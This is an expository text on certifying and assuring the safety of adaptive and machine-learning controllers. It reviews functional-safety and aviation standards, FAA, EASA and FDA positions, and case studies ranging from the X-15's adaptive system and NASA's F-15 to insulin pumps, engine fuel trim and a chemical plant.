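The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the part on software, makes no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" or "dynamic reconfiguration" at SIL 1, and lists both as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended, but they have to record their reasons and agree them with the assessor.

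The first entry concerns software that uses AI to predict or correct faults. The second concerns a computer system that moves its tasks to the remaining hardware when part of it fails. Neither describes an adaptation law, so the entries do not ban adaptive control, though an assessor could reasonably extend the same caution to a controller that changes its own gains.

### The classification in TR 5469

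ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known at publication. One component can fall into several classes. For example, the program library that runs a neural network may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III.

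A second scale describes what the AI is used for:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning allowed in the example table |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Part of the safety-related system, with (A1) or without (A2) automated decisions | During development only |
| B1, B2 | A tool for developing that system, with the same distinction | During development only |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | During development only |
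| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | Also in operation |

At Level D the class of technology makes no difference, because safety doesn't depend on the AI.

The boundary between C and D matters most for adaptive control. TR 5469 gives an example of Level C in which an AI technique raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the adapting burner controller does. Its example for Level D is separation by a "sandbox" or a hypervisor, software that keeps programs on one computer apart. This separation stops the burner controller from corrupting the valve's program, but the controller and the valve still act on the same furnace. To reach Level D, the operator would also have to show that the lockout keeps the number of demands on the valve within what its designers assumed.

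Very few adapting controllers would qualify under a strict reading of the table, since most can drive a plant towards conditions that trigger its protection system. But the table is labelled as an example, and it appears in a technical report, which sets no requirements.

TR 5469 warns that if a model keeps improving in service, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. A model that doesn't change may also stop matching its operating conditions, as when a machine runs faster than it did during training and the old safety distance becomes too short. TR 5469 says that systems should ideally detect such drift and adapt to it, but that engineers must then know when an update is safe and how to detect one that has failed. Together with the example table, this suggests that people should verify updates before release.

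### The standards that come next

ISO and IEC are turning this material into TS 22440, a series of technical specifications, which can contain requirements. The proposal for the guidance part, *Artificial intelligence – Functional safety and AI systems – Part 2*, describes a joint working group of AI specialists and functional-safety specialists. The guidance would cover AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that protect an AI-controlled system, and AI as a development tool. Comments on the committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. The IEC has also been revising IEC 61508.

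For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the safety work on an AI system beyond its release. Manufacturers monitor the system in the field and reassess a retrained version before releasing it. This suits the cycle of freezing, verifying and releasing described earlier better than it suits a controller that changes its own parameters while driving.

Until these documents mature, developers have to make their own safety arguments. The IET, a British engineering institution, writes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those the safety standards recommend, so developers need alternative safety arguments. It also asks developers to keep data and learning algorithms under the same configuration control as software and hardware, so that they always know which version is in use. For an adapting controller,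 that would mean recording the learned parameters as well as the program.

### Why DO-178C expects a fixed answer

In aviation, ARP4754A covers the development of aircraft systems, ARP4761 covers the safety assessment, and DO-178C covers the software. System engineers should write correct and complete requirements before software development starts. DO-178C is a process for showing that the code meets those requirements.

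Developers break each high-level requirement into low-level ones and trace every piece of code to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements, each with an expected result, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a requirement may be missing or the code may do something nobody asked for. The method works only if someone can write down in advance what the software should do.

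Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that developers cannot solve this for an adaptive controller at the software level alone. If the requirements don't define acceptable adaptation, perfect compliance with DO-178C only proves that the code implements inadequate requirements. They therefore start with five objectives for the whole system, written with an adaptive flight controller in mind:

| Objective | Some suggested techniques | A remaining difficulty |
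|---|---|---|
| Show during development that the adaptation is stable and converges | Mathematical models, Lyapunov proofs, a maximum convergence time | Parameters may settle on wrong values |
| Keep it stable and convergent in operation | Limits on inputs and learned parameters, monitors with recovery logic | Monitors can miss slow drift |
| Let it control the aircraft only when appropriate | Health monitoring and confidence measures | A false alarm can engage it on a healthy aircraft |
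| Avoid dangerous jumps when it engages or disengages | A fader, and learning before it takes over | It must learn from commands it did not give |
| Stop it adapting to noise or drifting when there is little to learn from | A dead band, and updates only when the inputs vary enough | A small dead band slows drift without stopping it |

The first objective is probably too strong as written. In the earlier example of model reference adaptive control, the tracking error can vanish without the gain reaching its ideal value. A requirement on the tracking error would be easier to prove and closer to what is needed for safety.

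Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest L1 adaptive control as a design with proven stability and convergence. A developer should be ready to explain why the aircraft needs it, given the dispute over whether L1 control improves on a fixed controller.

### Three DO-178C objectives in detail

With those system objectives in place, the FAA study works through the objectives of DO-178C. Some, such as following coding standards or keeping programs apart on a shared computer, seem no harder to meet for an adaptive system. Three others are harder, and the cruise control shows why.

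DO-178C lists compliance of the finished program with its high-level requirements as objective A-6.1, and with its low-level requirements as A-6.3. Testers usually choose inputs from across the normal range. For an adapting controller they would also have to choose learned states, which cannot be enumerated in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend proofs and Monte Carlo simulation alongside the tests.

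For the car, the proof that the error stays within 9 km/h covers all gains from 5 to 19. But the proof is about an equation, while the objective concerns the program running on the car's computer. The study found that tools for connecting the two were still lacking. Developers would therefore have to test that the computer calculates each command and each new gain as the equation assumes, including its rounding and timing. Timing can depend on what the controller has learned. For example, a network that adds neurons as it learns needs longer for each update.

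Objective A-7.1, that test procedures are correct, requires a correct expected result for every test, which is hard to supply when the controller's learned state is unknown. However, according to the study, its example controller is deterministic once testers fix all the starting conditions, including the learned values.

A tester can therefore load a gain of 12 into the car's controller and apply an error of 2 km/h. The controller should command 24 points of throttle. The test rig then returns a speed increase of 2.4 km/h, from which the controller should estimate b at 0.1 and change its gain to 10. Both expected results come from the adaptation law, and a mathematical model can generate thousands more. This method works only if testers can load and read the controller's learned values, so designers should include a way to do so from the start.

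Objectives A-7.5 to A-7.7 set three degrees to which tests must cover the structure of the code. For moderately critical software, tests must execute every statement. For more critical software, they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition within a decision independently affects the decision's outcome.

The car's limiter has two decisions. One lowers any gain above 19 to 19, and the other raises any gain below 5 to 5. Testing proposed gains of 4 and 25 executes every statement and takes both outcomes of each decision. Because each decision contains only one condition, these two tests achieve all three degrees of coverage. However, they only run the controller with gains of 5 and 19, leaving the roughly 16 million 32-bit values in between untested. Coverage is even less informative for a neural network, because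 the same few lines of arithmetic run whatever its weights are.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using formal proofs to check every path through the program, but say that this still wouldn't measure coverage of the learned states. A proof for all of Θ makes measuring that coverage less important for the car. For a controller without a proof, full structural coverage gives almost no evidence of whether testers have examined what the controller can learn.

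The study concludes that adaptive systems need no major change to the regulations. It proposes building a safety case, deriving system requirements from it, and then applying the latest software standards. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The researchers ran out of resources before completing their comparison with DO-178C, and they recommended trying the method on a real adaptive system.

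### Where the aviation authorities stand

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is more cautious than the study the agency had sponsored. It says systems that keep learning after approval may need new regulations, such as requirements for active performance monitoring or for recurrent certification, in which the authority would reapprove the system at intervals. The FAA expects its existing performance-based rules to suffice for systems that learn only before approval.

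Wilkinson and colleagues studied a flight controller whose desired behaviour engineers can write as a reference model. The roadmap covers machine learning in general, including large networks whose weights nobody can trace to a requirement. A controller with one bounded gain is much closer to the first case, but the roadmap's division into "learned" and "learning" systems groups it with the second case.

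SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the industry's main standard for machine learning in aviation. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only non-adaptive models trained on labelled examples. The committee says it rules out online learning to limit risk.

The first issue also goes no higher than design assurance level C. Aviation has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. A controller with full authority over an airliner's control surfaces would normally be level A, so even a frozen neural network in that role would fall outside the standard.

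The committee had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027, although adding that method would not by itself allow controllers that learn in flight.

In Europe, EASA's 2024 guidance covered models that developers freeze before approval. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to implement the EU's AI Act. The proposed specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The June 2026 draft guidance adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, but EASA did not list learning in service among the additions it announced.

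*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports on American research that ended in 2024. The research examined runtime assurance, the approach behind Simplex and action filters, but still called for new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

These standards do not ban adaptive learned controllers. When the FAA recognises a standard in an advisory circular, it accepts compliance as one way to meet a regulation, and applicants may propose another. The agency also agrees requirements for individual AI projects through documents called issue papers. But applicants must negotiate what counts as sufficient evidence, without knowing in advance whether the authority will accept it. The FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty is a barrier to adoption.

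### Does the exclusion make flying safer?

The best reason for the exclusion is that nobody has a general method to replace verification of a fixed version. IET recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large, and a learning flight controller meets both conditions. The exclusion also rules out less than it may seem to, because a frozen network can handle perception in poor visibility and prediction of the best flight path, which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give as problems that machine learning could help aviation solve.

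Damage is the main exception, because the controller has to adapt during the flight rather than in the next software release. Suppose that damage the conventional controller cannot handle occurs once in 10 million one-hour flights, and that an adaptive controller would save half of those aircraft. It would then prevent one accident in 20 million flights. Suppose also that the system wrongly switches to the adaptive controller once in 100,000 flights, and that one in 1,000 of those switches causes a crash. The adaptive controller would then cause one accident in 100 million flights, or one for every five it prevents.

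This aircraft would be safer with the adaptive controller, but the controller would fail certification. It causes a catastrophic failure once in 100 million hours, ten times the usual limit of once in a billion hours, and the traditional calculation does not count the accidents the controller prevents.

EASA accepts that some uses of AI improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary, EASA's 2026 draft would allow the required assurance level to drop by one step if a "net safety benefit" is demonstrated. The draft reportedly excludes the most catastrophic failures, so if that limit remains, the reduction would not help the controller in this example.

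The harms in such a comparison are easier to measure than the benefits. About 300,000 flights without a false switch would support a rate of one in 100,000, and about 3,000 simulated takeovers without a crash would support a rate of one in 1,000, if both samples represent the conditions that cause false switches. The claim that the controller saves half of the damaged aircraft depends on how well simulated damage matches real damage, which York could not settle either. A regulator would be right to doubt a benefit that rests on that claim alone. The developer could instead reduce false switches to one in a million flights, which would bring the accidents the controller causes down to the normal limit. The controller would then need no special credit.

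The exclusion is harder to defend where it depends only on whether a parameter changes in service. It treats a single gain, confined to a range that engineers have proved safe, the same as a network that can rewrite 10,000 weights. Yet a network with frozen weights can adapt through its hidden state and still be classed as non-adaptive. A better rule would require a safety argument that either covers every internal state the controller can reach or doesn't depend on that state. A simple adapting controller behind a verified filter could meet that rule, while many frozen networks would need more evidence than they do now.

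Small drones are the most likely place to try such a rule. The FAA wants to start gaining experience with AI where the risks are lower. It suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems that could cause a loss of control.

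## Adaptive controllers in flight and in service

By 2024, the FAA had never certified an adaptive flight control system for use in US airspace, according to *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024). But engineers have flown such systems in test aircraft since the late 1950s, and simpler kinds of adaptation run in insulin pumps and most modern petrol engines.

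### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work. A typical flight lasted about 12 minutes. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the MH-96, a self-adjusting control system on one of the three X-15s.

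The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rotation with a simple model of the desired response and multiplied the difference by a gain. It raised the gain until the control loop began a small, fast oscillation, then kept that oscillation below a preset size. This was meant to keep the gain at the edge of instability. In the earlier example with a 0.2-second delay, the same rule would raise the gain to about 6.6 and leave no margin.

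The gain had fixed upper and lower limits. The engineers had to reduce both after finding that the system could make the tail vibrate at its natural frequency. They also slowed the servos, which had shaken the pilot's stick because they could move faster than the control surfaces could follow.

The evidence for flying the system came from tests. Engineers connected the real electronics to a full-size copy of the X-15's controls on the ground, flew a prototype on an F-101 fighter, and then made seven acceptance flights. They had no general theory for proving such a system stable, because formal methods for adaptive control developed mostly after 1970.

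The MH-96 flew 65 times, starting in December 1961. It gave the aircraft nearly the same response across very different conditions without its designers needing accurate aerodynamic data. During re-entry it damped oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft, but in denser air pilots rated the two systems about the same.

The gain often missed its target. It stayed at its maximum in thin air, where the controls had almost no effect. As the aircraft descended and the controls regained their effect, slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the reduction in gain, so the gain could stay above the stable limit.

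On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large, slow commands had saturated the electronics and masked the fast oscillation that should have lowered the gain. The gain rose instead, and the pitch loop became unstable. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so the pitch oscillation left them unable to control roll.

### The 1967 accident

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member in a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

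Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstruct the sequence of events in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. An electrical disturbance slightly degraded control at 85,000 feet. The heading then drifted, and the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees to the right at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. It began its descent pointing at right angles to its flight path and entered a spin at Mach 5.

Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was upside down in a Mach 4.7 dive. The MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation that prevented recovery from the dive. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet under 15 g. At Mach 4.7, an aircraft diving straight down would cover those 53,000 feet in about 12 seconds.

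Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, assuming that the electrical disturbance removed 80 per cent of the right tail surface's effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifted, dived and spun much as the real one had, and the adaptive gain oscillated. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that adds an adaptive correction to a gain schedule. Its adaptation law excludes error caused by actuators reaching their limits, so saturation does not cause incorrect adaptation. The new controller recovered from the same failure.

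They conclude that such a controller would have made all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safe. One simulated failure cannot support that claim. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption, and the new controller used more measurements than the MH-96, so its success does not show how much the better adaptation law helped. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also found that electrical, control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions, and a better control law would not have fixed his instruments.

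The accident does not show that adaptive control was more dangerous than fixed gains. The adaptive aircraft made about a third of the programme's flights, so a fatal accident unrelated to the control system had about a one-in-three chance of happening to it. The earlier losses of roll control are stronger evidence against the MH-96, because they showed that its gain could rise when it needed to fall.

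### NASA's F-15 with a learning network

Four decades later, NASA flew the F-15 described earlier, in which a neural network learned corrections to a conventional controller's commands. A term in the adaptation law restrained the growth of the network's weights. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues explain how the project made the system safe enough to fly with a pilot aboard.

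The team simulated two kinds of damage on the undamaged aircraft. Software could lock the left stabilator, a movable tail surface, at up to 4 degrees from its normal position. It could also change how strongly the canards responded to the aircraft's angle of attack, or reverse that response.

Larson and colleagues write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that tracking errors and weights stay bounded. But Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, say that the project's attempt to prove stability by Lyapunov methods "was not conclusive". Both statements can be true if the theorem holds for the design equations but the team could not show that the aircraft satisfied the theorem's assumptions.

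The safety argument therefore did not rely on the proof. The network ran on a single computer, while the conventional controller ran on four redundant ones. The team assumed that the single computer could send a hardover, a sudden and sustained extreme command, at any time. Even then, the acceleration could change by no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight, and structural loads could not exceed 80 per cent of the design limit.

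The first safeguard disconnected the network if the aircraft left the permitted range for speed, altitude, angle of attack, acceleration or other quantities. It failed in simulation. After a pitch hardover, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. After a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the safeguard did not disconnect the network, even though the aircraft's response was unacceptable. These limits had the same flaw as a Simplex monitor that acts only after the plant has left the recoverable set.

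The engineers added a floating limiter, which watches the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It works in five steps:

1. It places a window around the network's current command.
2. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the network wants.
3. The window follows the command, but only slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge.
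4. At the edge, the limiter slows the command and tells the network to stop learning.
5. If the command stays at the edge too long, the conventional controller takes over, and the network's contribution fades out over one second.

For pitch, the published window setting is 52 degrees per second squared, and the range limit is 300. Before a simulated failure, the window could move only 1 degree per second squared each second. A hardover towards 300 would therefore stop near 52, and the limiter would disconnect the network after a tenth of a second at the window's edge.

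| Simulated condition when the hardover began | Peak vertical acceleration without the limiter | With the limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed canard response | 11 g | About 2.5 g |
| Locked left stabilator | 8.5 g | About 2.5 g |

With the canard failure, the predicted load on the forward fuselage rose to more than 200 per cent of the design limit without the floating limiter, but stayed well below 80 per cent with it.

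Before flight, the team repeated such simulations with the hardover starting at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If any run exceeded the 80 per cent load limit, the team flew that condition only if further runs with recorded pilot inputs stayed within the limit. This tests a limiter well because the hardover represents the worst the network could do, whatever it has learned.

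A network that has to compensate for damage must issue larger commands than one on a healthy aircraft. The engineers therefore programmed the window to move faster after a simulated failure, at rates that depended on the failure's type and size. The flight computers created each failure, so they didn't have to detect it. A production version would need a detector for real damage, and a false detection would loosen the protection.

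In one simulator session without a failure, four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout each test. They stayed small and did no harm, but stability theory predicts this kind of slow drift when the controller has little to learn from.

In a flight at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet with the left stabilator locked, the aircraft's response closely matched the simulation. This is good evidence for the accuracy of the simulator on which the load limits depended. The floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times during the programme, but Burken and Larson do not give the number of engagements, so we cannot calculate a disconnection rate.

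Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, who evaluated the flights for NASA, found that adaptation generally improved the pitch response after the stabilator failure but tended to cause pilot-induced oscillations in roll. The project showed that limits can make an unproven network safe to test, but not that the network would help a pilot land a damaged aircraft.

### Reinforcement learning on a business jet

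Konatala and colleagues tested a more ambitious controller on a Cessna Citation II in 2022 and 2023. It started each trial with no prior information about the aircraft. For about 20 seconds, it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and fitted a simple model to the response. It then learned to follow pitch or roll commands through reinforcement learning. In most of the later trials, it kept updating both the model and the control law as it flew.

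The limits were mainly operational. In each trial, the learned controller handled only pitch or roll, at altitudes of at least 2,000 metres. Engineers watched the important quantities on a live display, and the aircraft had conventional cable controls as well as its experimental fly-by-wire system.

Before the flights, a search program looked for the combination of errors in weight distribution, inertia and aerodynamics that made the controller perform worst. The engineers then retuned the controller for that worst case. They had also planned to run the flight computer against a real-time simulation, but could not connect the aircraft model in time.

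| Test campaign | Trials | Trials that did not meet the specification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 |

In two of the 2022 failures, the controller learned the model with the wrong sign. The same mistake in the cruise control would produce the reversed gain of −10 discussed earlier. Fixing the sign of the estimate in advance would have prevented this, since we know which way a healthy elevator turns an aircraft. But the designers wanted a controller that did not need this knowledge, and a fixed sign would also stop it from adapting to damage that reverses a control.

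Both failures in December 2023 came when the crew extended the flaps to 15 degrees, then to 40, and retracted them while the controller was learning. It coped with flap changes to 15 degrees and with landing gear changes. These changes represented damage, but were much milder than losing part of a wing. The team had not yet tested the controller against engine failure, turbulence or formal measures of handling quality, although it was built to cope with unforeseen faults.

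### A guided bomb and a combat aircraft

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a tail kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. In the 2000s, Boeing engineers added an adaptive correction to its conventional autopilot, tested it in drops and put it into production on a 500-pound version. The correction compensates for differences between the bomb's predicted and actual aerodynamics, which change when engineers fit different equipment.

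A bomb with an adaptive controller is unusually easy to test as a whole, because the controller learns only between release and impact, so each drop contains its complete adaptation history. The number of drops still limits the claim. Thirty drops without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The conventional autopilot provides a known baseline, but no pilot can take over after release.

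The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can fly under the control of experimental software. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported in 2024 that learned controllers had flown it in 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. The controllers learned in simulation, and developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code between flights over the programme. This process is therefore closer to the cycle of freezing, checking and releasing than to online adaptation.

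Safety pilots in the cockpit could disconnect the software, and so could the aircraft's own systems when it approached set limits. DARPA said the pilots did not have to intervene during the dogfights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that closing speed they would meet in about 1.1 seconds, so relying on a pilot to take over is weak protection against a late wrong turn, and the software needs a separation limit that acts much earlier.

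### Insulin pumps that adapt to the patient

An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a controller that adjusts the dose, often every five minutes. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) lists four commercial product families, including Tandem's Control-IQ, which uses a simple regression to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead.

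Adaptive controllers differ in how much they learn. The Omnipod 5 re-estimates the patient's daily insulin need each time the patient changes the disposable pump, about every three days. This one main quantity changes slowly and is much easier to bound than a network's weights.

The main danger is that nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. Suppose a pump learns during a patient's illness that one unit lowers glucose by 25 mg/dL. After the patient recovers, one unit lowers it by 50, but the pump still uses the old estimate. To lower glucose from 220 to 120, it calculates a dose of 4 units, which would lower it by 200, to a life-threatening 20. By the time the sensor shows the fall, suspending delivery may be too late.

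Dose limits reduce this risk even if the estimate is wrong. Control-IQ gives only 60 per cent of a calculated automatic correction, at most once an hour, and never more than 6 units. In the example, 60 per cent is 2.4 units, which lowers glucose to 100, a normal value. A larger error in the estimate would still be dangerous, so the system also reduces or stops delivery when it predicts low glucose.

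Bagheri and colleagues build part of a safety case for an automated insulin delivery system. The system's requirements include stopping at a maximum dose, suspending delivery when measured or predicted glucose is too low, and safely interrupting automatic control when it cannot be trusted. They mark each claim that depends on whether the developer means one patient or a whole population. This distinction matters for adaptation because a range that is safe for most adults may be dangerous for a small child.

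The published requirements also contain a serious mistake. One requires the controller to infuse additional insulin while glucose is below a target, which would lower it further. The word should presumably be "above". Another requires glucose to stay between 70 and 180 at all times, which no current system can guarantee after an unannounced meal, so a safety case built on that requirement would soon fail.

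In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these controllers under special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device. Since 2019, the special controls for interoperable insulin controllers have required clinical evidence, a study of how people use the device, reliable data links with the pump and sensor, and risk controls traced to specific hazards.

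A 2022 law also allows manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, allows a plan to include changes that software makes automatically or that differ between patients. The plan acts much like a declared Θ, and aviation's main draft standard for machine learning does not offer this option.

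In a six-month randomised trial of Control-IQ with 168 people, Brown and colleagues reported in 2019 that users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while the comparison group stayed at 59. In a three-month trial of the Omnipod 5 with 240 people, time in range rose from about 53 to 68 per cent in children and from 65 to 74 per cent in adults. The Omnipod 5 trial compared people's results with those on their earlier treatment instead of with a separate group's, so some of the gain could have come from closer attention during the study.

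The Omnipod trial recorded three cases of severe low glucose in about 60 patient-years, which the investigators did not attribute to a malfunction of the automated delivery. A trial of this size cannot rule out rare failures of the adaptation. Even with no such failures in 60 patient-years, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on their rate would be one in 20 patient-years.

Several serious recalls involved ordinary faults around the controller:

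- Medtronic recalled pumps from 2019 because a broken retainer ring could let the insulin cartridge come loose.
- Insulet corrected an Omnipod 5 phone app in 2023 because it could ignore a decimal point typed at the start of a dose.
- Tandem corrected a phone app in 2024 because it could drain the pump's battery. The FDA reported 224 injuries.

A safety case that covered only the adaptive algorithm would have missed all three. The dropped decimal point could turn 0.5 units into 5, a larger error than the illness in the example would cause.

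### Fuel trim under a torque monitor

A petrol engine runs cleanly when it burns about 14.7 kilograms of air for each kilogram of fuel. The engine computer calculates the amount of fuel from a stored table and corrects it using readings from an oxygen sensor in the exhaust. If the same correction recurs, the computer stores it as a long-term fuel trim. For instance, when a dirty injector delivers 10 per cent too little fuel, the trim settles at about +11 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1.

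Manufacturers limit the fuel trim, often to about 25 per cent in either direction. California's diagnostic rules require the car to treat the fuel system as faulty when adaptation has used all the adjustment the manufacturer allows. This addresses the problem of adaptation hiding a fault, but the rule gives the driver no warning while the trim is still within its limit.

Unintended acceleration is a more urgent hazard, and a separate safety function handles it. In the E-Gas scheme, which German carmakers developed together, a monitoring program calculates the torque permitted by the driver's pedal position and compares it with an estimate of the torque the engine is producing. If the engine produces too much, the monitor can limit the throttle or cut the fuel. A further layer checks the computer that runs the monitor.

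The trim can do little to accelerate the car, because the torque of a conventional petrol engine depends mainly on how much air enters it. Even 25 per cent too much fuel would not make the car surge, though it could damage the catalytic converter. The safety argument can therefore treat the trim as a bounded source of error in the torque estimate. Engineers have to show that the monitor works with the trim at both limits, but they don't have to test every combination of stored trims.

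Millions of cars use adaptive fuel trim, so its record is much longer than that of any adaptive aircraft. That record supports narrow corrections under an independent monitor, but it provides little evidence about a controller that could also command the throttle.

### Reinforcement learning in a chemical plant

In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using waste heat. The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in 2023.

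This controller, too, learned mainly before use. It learned on a simulator, and engineers compared its behaviour with past operating data before they connected it to the column. During the 35 days it handled normal operation and some changes in weather, but that period was too short to show how it would behave in a fault that occurs once in ten years.

In a process plant, a separate safety system can close valves or shut down heating regardless of what the controller has learned, under the same conditions as the furnace valve described earlier. Operators also have more time than pilots, because a large column takes minutes or hours to respond to many changes. A blocked outlet or a runaway reaction can develop faster, so each hazard needs its own response time.

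Google's data-centre cooling system is a clearer example of a controller improving after deployment. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in 2018 that the system's energy savings had risen from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent as it gathered more data. Every five minutes, the system proposed settings within the operators' limits. The local control system checked those settings again before using them, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. The five-minute interval leaves time for checks that a flight controller updating every 20 milliseconds could not complete.

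### Authority, speed and fallback

| Case | What the learned or adaptive part could do | How fast harm could develop | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 | Change gains that affected full tail movement | Seconds | Mechanical controls without automatic damping |
| NASA F-15 | Add corrections inside a moving window | A second or two | Conventional controller on four computers |
| Citation II | Control pitch or roll at altitude | Seconds | Pilots using conventional controls |
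| JDAM | Correct a conventional autopilot | Seconds | No pilot or second attempt after release |
| X-62A | Fly the whole aircraft, with learning between flights | About a second in close combat | Safety pilots and automatic disconnection |
| Insulin pump | Change doses up to a limit | Tens of minutes to hours | Preset delivery or manual dosing |
| Fuel trim | Change fuel by about a quarter | Gradual damage to the exhaust system | Stored fuel table and torque monitor |
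| Distillation column | Move process valves | Often minutes to hours | Operators and a separate safety system |

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues write in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification* that a non-adaptive program has to supervise the adaptive controller in nearly all cases. The F-15 shows why that program needs to act on commands when harm develops quickly. Its first safeguard had a sound fallback but acted only after the aircraft's acceleration rose. The floating limiter used the same fallback but acted earlier, which cut the simulated peak acceleration from about 10.5 g to 2.3 g.

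More time does not always make a fallback effective, because some actions cannot be reversed. An operator can often correct a wrong valve setting, but insulin cannot be removed once a pump has delivered it. For irreversible actions, the safety case has to limit how much harm the controller can commit to before the effects are measurable. The 60 per cent rule for automatic corrections sets such a limit, even when the learned estimate is wrong.

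The available fallback also depends on whether the plant still works as designed. NASA's conventional controller could safely take over from a bad network on the F-15 because the aircraft's only failure was simulated. An aircraft missing part of a wing might need the network to stay in the air, so disconnecting it could cause a crash. None of these cases provides evidence that an adaptive controller with full authority can safely handle that situation. The Citation tests came closest, but they used flaps and landing gear in place of damage, and pilots were ready to take over.
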